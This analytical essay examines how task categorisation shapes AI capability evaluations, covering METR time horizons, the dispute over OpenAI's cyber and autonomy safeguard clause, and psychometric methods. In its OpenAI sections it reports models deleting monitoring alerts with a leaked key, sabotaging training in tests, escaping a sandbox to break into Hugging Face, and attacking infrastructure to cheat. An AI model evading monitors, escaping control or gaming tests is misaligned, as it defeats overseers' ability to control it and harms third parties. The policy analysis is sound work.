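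Even someone choosing honestly may look harder for reasons to refile a scenario when the model's failure surprises them, and never give the same scrutiny to a scenario the model passed.

### Time horizons and the mix of tasks

How a task is filed matters even when an evaluator combines several domains into one measure. The best-known such measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks for public models. A 50 per cent horizon of two hours means METR would expect the model to succeed about half the time at tasks like those in its suite that take a human expert two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

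METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped function from the earlier formula for ability. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), β averaged about 0.6 on its original suite. At that value, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and the 80 per cent horizon is about a fifth of the 50 per cent horizon.

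Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

METR needed new tasks because its previous suite, Time Horizon 1.1, gave unreliable estimates above 16 hours. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists that suite's contents as 157 software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks, five research-engineering environments, and 66 software actions that take people less than a minute. METR's horizon therefore partly measures cyber skill, and its value depends on how many cyber tasks the suite includes.

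To see how much this could matter, suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours on software tasks and 3 hours on cyber tasks. If both sets cover the same range of lengths and β is 0.6 for each, the length at which the model succeeds half the time overall would be:

| Cyber share of the suite | Combined horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| One quarter | 8.6 hours |
| One half | 6 hours |
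| All | 3 hours |

Moving one task in a suite of 228 would usually have a small effect, but adding or removing a whole domain could halve the result. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of two equals less than four months of progress. That may not matter much for a long-run forecast, but it could affect a developer's decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Gaps between real domains can be much larger than in this example. In 2025 METR found that horizons for using a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, although both were growing at similar rates. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

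Separate cyber horizons exist, but they are hard to compare with METR's. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours on METR's suite. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, put the same model's cyber horizon at about 3 hours. This gap does not establish that the model was four times better at software than at hacking.

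But the computing budget could explain much of the difference. Lyptus limited models to two million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failed tasks with ten million tokens. That change is nearly as large as the apparent gap between the two domains for Opus 4.6.

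AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it measures its own cyber horizons. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle, with 80 per cent reliability, cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes. This estimate can't be compared directly with METR's 50 per cent figures, because the higher reliability alone could make a horizon several times shorter.

### Why a few long tasks matter so much

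Refiling a task changes a time horizon estimate most when the task is long, because suites have few long tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that, of 96 METR tasks with measured human times, three quarters took less than 1.3 hours. Cotra gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon, which is wide partly because the suite had so few long tasks.

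AISI's cyber suite has only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. If AISI moved the sixth task to another category, it would have no record of GPT-5.5 failing a long task, and so even less evidence of where the model's reliability starts to fall.

The essay *How to game the METR plot* describes a similar weakness in METR's original suite. It says that the range from two to four hours contained only about six samples, mostly from cybersecurity contests, and suggests that this is why Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored zero in that range. On this view, a developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training it on such contests, even if its ability to do other long tasks barely improved. The argument is partly speculative, but it identifies a real problem with treating a horizon as a measure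 of general autonomy, because the skill that decides the result may differ from one task length to another.

Success also varies a lot between tasks of similar length. METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Refiling a few of the tasks it always failed would therefore change its success rate much more than it would if failures were spread randomly across tasks.

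Even the grouping of tasks within a suite can change the result. METR gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other, so that a large family of similar tasks does not dominate the result. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a task in a family of nine has a weight of one third. If researchers moved that task to a family of its own, its weight would triple, although its suite and score would stay the same.

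The effect of refiling a task also depends on where the model's horizon falls in the range of task lengths. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Within that range, a small change in a model's measured ability could therefore change its horizon a lot. Outside it, difficulty rose more steadily with human time, so the same refiling should matter less.

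Trends seem more robust than levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the estimates of how long METR's tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis did not test changes to the mix of domains, but these could also affect levels more than trends if the domains improve at similar rates. A steady trend would then be good evidence that models were improving quickly, but it would not settle whether a particular model had crossed a fixed threshold.

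## When has a category boundary decided what a developer had to do?

The best-documented case is GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity but judged that it lacked long-range autonomy. One reading of the company's framework is that the cyber rating alone required safeguards that OpenAI did not have. OpenAI read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy, so under its interpretation GPT-5.3-Codex did not need them.

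### What the framework required

The Preparedness Framework has a table that describes the risk at each threshold in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. For High cybersecurity, OpenAI requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect against harm from the model itself, such as damage it could do while OpenAI's staff use it. The safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy.

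The table's risk column lists two dangers. The first is that attackers could use the model to automate and multiply existing kinds of attack. The second is that a model that also has "a Long-range Autonomy capability" could get past sandboxing or monitoring, which "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". The table doesn't show which safeguard is meant for which danger.

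When OpenAI published the model's system card on 5 February, it had been monitoring internal use of its Codex models for five months. The monitoring was asynchronous, so it could review actions but not block them as they happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal use, in which it would have to show that its protections were sufficient. It could have tried to show this another way, for example by arguing that the model was well aligned, but the card only briefly remarks that monitoring suggested a low tendency to misbehave.

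OpenAI said in a note that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Readers might think that the safeguards were required for any model with High cyber capability, whatever its autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the "intended meaning" was to require them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

### The charge under California law

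The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required major developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and has forbidden misleading statements about compliance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which gives the Midas Project's side of the dispute.

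OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied. A spokesperson said GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The California Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

Several outside readers rejected the claim of ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, came to the same conclusion.

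The Midas Project also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model. This seems right on either reading. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, pointed out that SB 53 lets a company change its safety plan as needed. OpenAI had noticed the problem before the release, and a short amendment would have settled what the framework required from then on. Instead, OpenAI explained its intention in the system card and left the change for a later version.

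The charge that OpenAI misled the public is weaker. Gallagher contrasts the card's introduction, where OpenAI says it is activating the safeguards associated with a High rating, with OpenAI's later admission about misalignment safeguards. The introduction gives too favourable an impression, but OpenAI disclosed the gap in the same document.

In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Mowshowitz says OpenAI appears to have violated the law in a meaningful way, but he objects that the law would punish OpenAI for making a good commitment and being honest about not meeting it. He thinks the possible fines are so small that he wouldn't delay the release by even a day to avoid them. If so, a company has little financial reason to keep a specific promise, though it may have some reason to write vaguer ones.

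### Which reading fits the text better?

The framework's method for choosing safeguards gives some support to OpenAI's reading. OpenAI says it first identifies the plausible ways a severe harm could occur in a given deployment, then chooses safeguards that address them. The only danger in the High cyber row that clearly involves a misaligned model also involves long-range autonomy. A model without that ability does not pose the danger in the form described, so safeguards against it might seem unnecessary.

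The ambiguity predates February 2026. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written ten months earlier, says that High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards, and adds in a footnote that they might apply only if the model also has long-range autonomy. Its author was a careful and fairly hostile reader with no release to defend, so this is good evidence that the wording was unclear, though not that OpenAI's interpretation was the better one.

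The critics' best textual argument comes from the framework's appendix, which lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims OpenAI could use to meet the safeguard requirement. OpenAI would support this claim with evaluations of long-range autonomy showing that the model "cannot act autonomously as described in the threat model". But if the requirement applied only to models with long-range autonomy, no model subject to it could meet it this way.

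This suggests that a lack of autonomy was meant to be a way of meeting the requirement, not an exemption from it. If so, OpenAI must produce evaluations that show a lack of autonomy, whereas if the requirement applied only to autonomous models, OpenAI could say that it has no evidence of autonomy. The argument isn't conclusive, since OpenAI calls the appendix illustrative, but it makes sense of both columns and the appendix.

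OpenAI's reading also makes the cyber entry partly redundant, because a model with both cyber abilities and long-range autonomy would already need a report on misalignment safeguards under the framework's separate entry for long-range autonomy. OpenAI could answer that the autonomy entry lists this report only as a "potential" response, while the cyber entry makes it mandatory for cyber models.

The safeguards column also requires that the internal deployment be large-scale. OpenAI doesn't rely on this condition in its note, and internal use seems to have been extensive. According to the launch announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, the Codex team used early versions of the model to debug its own training, manage deployment and diagnose test results.

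OpenAI's reading also depends on the assumption that a misaligned model would need long-range autonomy to do serious damage from inside the company. That is plausible for stealing its own weights and running elsewhere, but less clear for sabotage, because a model that staff use all day could do harm in short steps. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-5.3-Codex short tasks with instructions to sabotage another model's training. OpenAI reports a mean best-of-ten score of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that such gains could weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on what a model cannot do. But its tests did not show whether the model could hide the sabotage under realistic monitoring, and Apollo found a low rate of covert misbehaviour overall.

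On balance the critics have the better reading of the text, but calling the passage unambiguous goes too far.

### Did GPT-5.3-Codex have long-range autonomy?

Even if OpenAI was right about the clause, it still had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, or at least that it had good reason to think so. This part of its defence is weaker, because OpenAI had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench.

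GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3 per cent on version 2.0 of that benchmark, the only proxy OpenAI named, while its predecessor scored 64 per cent, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI had no autonomy threshold to compare the score with, so it is hard to see how the score could be evidence that the model lacked the ability, though a command-line test may not be very good evidence that it had the ability either.

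The cybersecurity part of the system card contains more relevant evidence. OpenAI says there that the model's multi-step attacks on simulated networks suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". It uses these results to support the High cyber rating but does not explain how they affected its judgement on autonomy. That judgement, on OpenAI's own reading, decided whether it had to apply the extra safeguards.

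One run of EDR Evasion is directly relevant to the danger in the risk column. The model set off so many alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. The model then found a key in a log, used it to delete the alerts, and retrieved its target. OpenAI had left the key exposed by accident, and the model failed when it tried similar methods after the company fixed the mistake. The run is some evidence that the model could interfere with monitoring, though only when the monitoring had a serious flaw.

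The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, saw the model work for much longer. The model kept making meaningful progress on difficult cyber tasks and found new results after "tens of hours of analysis" and 50 million or more tokens. It did this partly through *compaction*, in which a model condenses its earlier work so it can continue past the limit on how much text it can handle at once.

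CAISI's observation doesn't show that the model has long-range autonomy, which under OpenAI's definition means acting without human direction. CAISI's experts were using the model to look for bugs, and the card contains no information on how much guidance they gave it. Persistence over tens of hours is an important part of long-range autonomy, but choosing targets and running an entire attack could require other abilities.

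Some results are evidence against the model's autonomy. Irregular found that the model sometimes stopped before solving a challenge, often because it asked for hints or gave up despite instructions not to. The testers then told it to resume. An attacker could easily write a script to do the same, so the model's failure on every CyScenarioBench challenge is stronger evidence.

The evidence did not show whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. What OpenAI had to do therefore depended on how to interpret the clause and how to treat uncertainty.

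| Reading of the framework | Consequence for GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|
| High cyber capability alone requires the safeguards | OpenAI owed them |
| High cyber capability requires them, but OpenAI can meet the requirement by showing that the model lacks autonomy | OpenAI owed a demonstration that it had no robust evaluation to support |
| The model must have both abilities, and counts as autonomous unless OpenAI can rule it out | OpenAI probably owed them |
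| The model must have both abilities, and counts as autonomous only if the evidence shows it | OpenAI did not owe them |

Only the last reading clearly supports OpenAI's decision, and it conflicts with OpenAI's precautionary approach to the cyber rating. Mowshowitz praises that approach and says OpenAI should have taken it for autonomy too.

His version of the argument is slightly wrong in saying that OpenAI admitted it could not rule out High capability in autonomy. Long-range autonomy has no High level, and OpenAI actually admitted that it lacked robust evaluations. This gives OpenAI a possible reason to treat the two abilities differently, since the model had no autonomy threshold to cross. It isn't a very good reason, because OpenAI itself had made a safeguard depend on an ability for which it had set no threshold. In April 2025 it had said it was working on ways to measure that ability,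 and ten months later it still had none that it considered robust.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the company had paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

That same week OpenAI disclosed a more serious incident. Two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could test their full cyber abilities, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

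The critics renewed their charge in Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*. Johnston recalls that OpenAI told the Midas Project in February, in reply to its criticism, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. He says the models that broke into Hugging Face clearly had such autonomy, and he asks where the safeguards are now. Nolan notes that the models reportedly worked independently for days.

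The incident makes OpenAI's reading of the clause much less useful as a defence. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, and if the models also had long-range autonomy, large-scale internal use required the safeguards under either reading. The incident doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model with different abilities.

OpenAI could still argue that the requirement did not cover this activity. The framework refers to large-scale internal deployment, and a cyber evaluation with reduced safeguards may not count as deployment. In September OpenAI said that, based on retrospective testing, it believed its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the main failure was running the models without comparable protection during testing, and even a clear rule about internal deployment might not have prevented the incident.

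In February, before the break-in, OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex tended towards the kinds of misalignment it feared. After the break-in, it built a simulated test with very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra, the later model, never did. The test made cheating unusually tempting, so 56 per cent is not an estimate of how often Sol would misbehave in ordinary work.

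### The separate dispute over "all severity levels"

The break-in also raised the question of whether the models had reached Critical in cybersecurity. One of the two ways to reach that level, unaided attacks on many critical systems, requires exploits "of all severity levels". Calvin told Nolan that the unreleased model appeared to meet the Critical criteria. Johnston thought a plain reading supported this, but said the flaws in the Hugging Face incident might not have been severe enough if the threshold requires something like deep control of a computer's operating system.

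The dispute is about how high the threshold is, so it would help to define the severity levels and list the systems that count as critical. Putting the break-in in another category would not settle the dispute, because everyone involved agrees that it is evidence about cybersecurity. A better test of autonomy would not settle it either, unless the doubt was about whether the models had human help.

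The other criterion for Critical, a novel attack on a hardened target, doesn't mention severity. People could still argue about whether the Hugging Face attack was novel or its target was hardened.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating in July and said it was conducting a review. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High and not Critical, but it didn't explain how the incident had affected that assessment.

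### Astra and the revised rules

On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra Critical in cybersecurity without needing to settle either argument. It was the first model to receive that rating. Experts had seen Astra go from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system, which is close to the kind of access Johnston had suggested the threshold might require. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident.

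OpenAI said it had to guard against two sources of severe harm, misuse by attackers and unauthorised actions by the model itself, and that the second applied to internal development as well as release. It did not make these protections depend on a separate finding about long-range autonomy, which was less needed because both routes to Critical already involve a model working largely on its own. When OpenAI released Astra two days later, it listed among its precautions an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use.

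This was close to what the critics had wanted for GPT-5.3-Codex, but it does not resolve the February dispute, because the contested wording applies to models rated High. A model could be rated High in cybersecurity even if it cannot complete a long attack alone.

The document with legal force in California has also changed. OpenAI says the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May, is now its framework under the state's law. By July, Nolan was describing the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment. The change does not affect OpenAI's obligations in February, but a similar complaint would be harder to bring under the new document.

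The new document does not require safeguards against misalignment at any particular cyber tier. OpenAI promises mitigations "appropriate" to a model's capability and use, and promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. The document covers internal use only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. It describes autonomy mainly in the loss-of-control tiers, which are largely exploratory. A critic would therefore have to show that OpenAI's safeguards were inappropriate, which is much harder than showing that a listed safeguard was missing. The top cyber tier still includes the phrase "of all severity levels", so the argument over that phrase could come up again.

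OpenAI promised in February to make its intended meaning explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework, which it was still rewriting in August. On 28 September, OpenAI called in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues, and said it was still working on a framework to codify such practices. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment tests and close monitoring as part of the company's approach to internal deployment. These statements suggest that OpenAI now regards misalignment safeguards as a normal part of using advanced models internally, but they are less specific than an amended clause about when a High cyber rating requires those safeguards.

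### Has the same thing happened at another company?

No comparable case at Anthropic or Google DeepMind seems to be documented. Gallagher describes several disputes between the Midas Project and other developers, but none depended on which capability category a result belonged to.

Google's dispute was about whether an update needed new tests. In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had run additional safety evaluations. The Midas Project suspected that Deep Think was running on a new model, because Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the Deep Think update.

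The closest parallel is at xAI, whose framework barred the deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Like OpenAI, xAI avoided a requirement by interpreting its scope narrowly, but the dispute was over which models the rule covered, not what the benchmark measured.

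Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4.6 also resembles part of the OpenAI case. After an OpenAI researcher criticised Anthropic for clearing that model for release in an ad hoc way, Calvin asked why the same criticism did not apply to OpenAI's finding on autonomy. Mowshowitz thinks both criticisms are fair. Both companies relied on judgement to conclude that a model lacked an ability, but Anthropic's decision concerned only the AI research threshold and did not depend on a second category.

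According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. OpenAI's reading of its cyber clause creates a similar pressure, because finding that a model lacks long-range autonomy removes a burdensome requirement even when the model's cyber rating stays the same.

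## What does psychometrics teach about test items that measure several abilities?

When OpenAI judged whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, it had to rely on tests built for other purposes. Exam designers have worked on a similar problem for decades, because a word problem in a maths exam tests reading as well as maths. *Psychometrics*, the study of how to measure mental abilities, has methods for recording which abilities a test item requires and working out what a failure shows about each one. It also has a way to check whether a category deserves its own score, and many categories in real exams fail that check.

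### Recording several skills for each task

A *Q-matrix* is a table with a row for each test item and a column for each skill. An entry is 1 if the item needs the skill and 0 if it doesn't. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1983 paper by Tatsuoka.

Here is a possible Q-matrix for four borderline tasks. The Last Ones is AISI's 32-step network attack, and EDR Evasion is OpenAI's scenario in which a model must avoid setting off alarms. The other two tasks are hypothetical.

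| Task | Hacking | Long unaided work | Persuasion | Concealment | Machine-learning engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EDR Evasion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Talk an employee into revealing a password | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Secretly sabotage a training run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Some of these entries are debatable. The Last Ones gets a 0 for concealment because AISI's April tests had no active defenders, but it would need a 1 if AISI added them. EDR Evasion may take enough steps to warrant a 1 for long unaided work.

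The password task needs only one of these skills but is still borderline, because the skill is persuasion and the likely harm is a cyberattack. A Q-matrix records only the skills a task requires, so testers also need a threat model to decide which thresholds the result is relevant to.

AI researchers have begun to build these tables for ordinary benchmarks. For *SkillEval* (2026), GPT-4o-mini listed the skills needed for each of 9,523 items, an average of 2.9 per item. Keeping only each item's main skill, as a one-category-per-task rule would, was "too coarse" and gave the statistical model too little information. But the full list contained 13,276 differently worded skills, so each applied to about two items on average, far too few to measure it. *Beyond Scores* (2026) avoids this by having a language model choose from a fixed list of abilities. Experts review the whole list and spot-check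 10 per cent of the labels. A safety framework would need far fewer columns, so experts could probably check every entry.

### What happens when the table is wrong?

Researchers use a *diagnostic model* to infer a test-taker's skills from the Q-matrix and the results. A common one, called DINA, assumes that an item requires every skill in its row:

η = α₁^q₁ × α₂^q₂ × …

Here α is 1 if the test-taker has a skill and 0 otherwise, and q is the Q-matrix entry for that skill. So η is 1 only if the test-taker has every skill the item requires. In that case the chance of success is 1 − s, where s is the chance of a careless *slip*. Otherwise it is g, the chance of a lucky *guess*. This is like a conjunctive threshold rule applied within a single task. In a related model, DINO, any one of the listed skills is enough.

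Researchers can't observe the correct Q-matrix for a real test, so they use simulations to study Q-matrix errors. They invent test-takers with known skills, generate their answers, and analyse those answers with a Q-matrix that contains deliberate errors.

Rupp and Templin (2008), in *The effects of Q-Matrix misspecification on parameter estimates and classification accuracy*, used a test of four skills whose items covered all 15 possible combinations, and changed one Q-matrix entry for each item. Deleting a needed skill made the estimated slip rate too high, and adding an unneeded skill did the same to the estimated guess rate. If testers left autonomy out of the Q-matrix row for The Last Ones, a model that hacks well but loses track of its plan would therefore look like a capable attacker that makes careless mistakes.

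The errors were especially harmful for test-takers whose combination of skills no longer appeared in the table. *Examining DIF in the Context of CDMs When the Q-Matrix Is Misspecified*, a study of bias in test items, notes that this had little effect on overall accuracy because each such group was small. That isn't very reassuring for a safety test, since OpenAI's cybersecurity clause is about models that combine strong hacking with long-range autonomy, and those may be rare.

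Gao, Miller and Liu (2017), in *The Impact of Q-matrix Misspecification and Model Misuse on Classification Accuracy*, compared different kinds of error. They simulated tests of four skills with 14 or 28 items and 500 to 5,000 test-takers, and repeated each set-up 1,000 times. They analysed the answers with DINA and more flexible models, including one that estimates how much each skill and combination of skills contributes. The table shows how often the analysis got all four of a test-taker's skills right, with 14 items, 5,000 test-takers and moderately correlated skills.

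| Error in the Q-matrix | Flexible model | DINA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | 64.8% |
| Every three-skill item loses a skill | 70.5% | 65.2% |
| Every two-skill item loses a skill | 54.2% | 51.5% |
| Every one-skill item gains a skill | 72.6% | 45.8% |
| Every two-skill item gains a skill | 72.5% | 53.2% |
| Seven skills omitted and seven added | 48.1% | 37.9% |

Filing each borderline task under one category is very close to removing a skill from every two-skill item. The flexible model did 18.5 percentage points worse after that removal, although only 6 of the 56 entries were wrong. In the simulation, the skill removed from each item was random. A cybersecurity team might always leave out autonomy, which could distort the results more consistently in one direction.

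Adding an unneeded skill did almost no harm in the flexible model, which can estimate that the extra skill makes no difference. DINA can't, because it assumes every listed skill is essential. Adding a skill to each one-skill item also left DINA with no item that tested a skill by itself. Gao and colleagues conclude that including a doubtful skill may be better than leaving it out. For safety tests, this seems right only if the analysis can give the extra skill no weight and some tasks still test each skill alone.

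Longer tests also improved accuracy much more than larger samples did. With a correct table, doubling the number of items raised the flexible model's accuracy from 72.7 to 89.3 per cent, while increasing the number of test-takers from 500 to 5,000 raised it by less than two points. This is useful because developers can write more tasks much more easily than they can find more models.

Even 500 test-takers is far more than most AI studies have. *Assessing the Performance of Diagnostic Classification Models in Small Sample Contexts* (Oka and Okada, 2021) simulated classes of 20, 40 and 160 students, with 0, 10 or 20 per cent of the Q-matrix entries wrong. In the DINA model with 20 good items, accuracy for each separate skill was 95.9 per cent with a correct Q-matrix, 93.5 per cent with 10 per cent of entries wrong, and 87.9 per cent with 20 per cent wrong. Accuracy for a student's whole set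 of skills fell further, from 85.6 to 76.8 and then 58.1 per cent. Modest errors in each skill can therefore produce a serious error when a rule depends on a combination, such as High cyber capability together with long-range autonomy.

The quality of the tasks mattered even more than the accuracy of the table. When slip and guess rates were between 25 and 40 per cent, the same method identified the whole set of skills correctly only 23.4 per cent of the time, even with every entry in the table correct.

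### What does failing a two-skill task show?

Diagnostic models treat a skill as present or absent. Other models measure skills on a continuous scale, and they differ on whether strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) applies both kinds to language models.

In a *compensatory* model, the skills add up:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

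Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the test-taker's levels of the two skills, a₁ and a₂ are the weights of those skills in the task, and d is how easy the task is. In a *non-compensatory* model, the test-taker must succeed at each part, so the chances multiply:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a₁(θ₁ − b₁))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−a₂(θ₂ − b₂)))

The difficulties of the two parts are b₁ and b₂. Suppose an AI model has a cyber skill of +2 and an autonomy skill of −1, with all weights equal to 1 and d, b₁ and b₂ equal to 0. In the compensatory model, the skills add up to +1, which gives a 73 per cent chance of success. In the non-compensatory model, the AI has an 88 per cent chance on the hacking part and a 27 per cent chance on the autonomy part, which multiply to a 24 per cent chance of success.

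| Cyber skill | Autonomy | Compensatory | Non-compensatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −1 | 73% | 24% |
| −1 | +2 | 73% | 24% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| +0.5 | +0.5 | 73% | 39% |

If the task is non-compensatory, a success rate of about 24 per cent could come from a model that hacks well but works poorly on its own, one that works well on its own but hacks poorly, or one that is middling at both. Failing a two-skill task therefore doesn't show that a model lacks either skill in particular.

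Success can be much more informative than failure. Suppose a task requires both hacking skill and autonomy, and no model fails by a slip or succeeds by a guess. Suppose also that testers think a model is equally likely to have or lack each skill, and that the skills are independent. One success would prove that the model has both. One failure would raise the chance that it lacks any given one of them only from 50 to 67 per cent. If the skills can compensate for each other, even success becomes ambiguous, because a model with very strong hacking skill might succeed with very little autonomy.

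Real attacks probably have features of both models. An AI model that can't exploit any flaw won't capture a network, however patient it is. But in EDR Evasion, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms, then found a leaked key and deleted the alerts, so its skill at exploiting mistakes made up for its poor concealment.

The same model's failure on every CyScenarioBench challenge is also hard to interpret. Irregular separately measured its success rates at network attack (86 per cent), exploiting flaws (72 per cent) and evasion (53 per cent). If a challenge required one success at each, and the results were independent, the model would succeed about 33 per cent of the time (0.86 × 0.72 × 0.53). It solved none, so the challenges were probably harder than the separate tests or required something else, such as long-term planning, but the score doesn't show which.

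Testers can learn more by removing one of the demands. If they gave the model in the worked example a complete plan, so that it needed only hacking skill, its success rate should rise from 24 to 88 per cent. If they gave it working exploits but no plan, the rate should rise only to 27 per cent. This pattern would be good evidence that autonomy was the weak point.

### When does a category deserve its own score?

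When a developer reports a separate score for each category of task, those scores are what psychometricians call *subscores*, scores on parts of a larger test. A subscore based on a few items can be so noisy that the total score estimates the ability the subscore is supposed to measure better than the subscore does.

*When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) proposes that a subscore is worth reporting only if it predicts the *true subscore* better than the total score does. The true subscore is the average a test-taker would get over many equivalent versions of the part of the test that the subscore covers.

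The comparison uses *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between test-takers. On a scale where 0 means no useful prediction and 1 means perfect prediction, the subscore's accuracy equals its own reliability. The total score's accuracy is:

(correlation between the true subscore and the true total)² × (reliability of the total)

Suppose a cybersecurity score has a reliability of 0.60, the total score across all categories has a reliability of 0.95, and the two true scores correlate at 0.90. The total score then accounts for 0.90² × 0.95, or 77%, of the variance in true cybersecurity scores, so it predicts them better than the cybersecurity score does, which accounts for 60%.

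Under a standard formula for the effect of test length, a 10-task cybersecurity test would need about 23 similar tasks to overtake the total score, if the total's reliability stayed the same.

Subscores on real exams often fail Haberman's test. Sinharay (2010), in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, reviewed 25 tests and found that 16 had no subscore with added value, and that only some of the subscores in the other nine had it. In his simulations, a subscore needed roughly 20 items to have added value, and its correlation with the other subscores, corrected for measurement error, had to be below about 0.85.

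Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, report results from an American exam for primary-school teachers, with 30 items in each subject.

| Subject | Accuracy of the subscore | Accuracy of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Language arts | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 |

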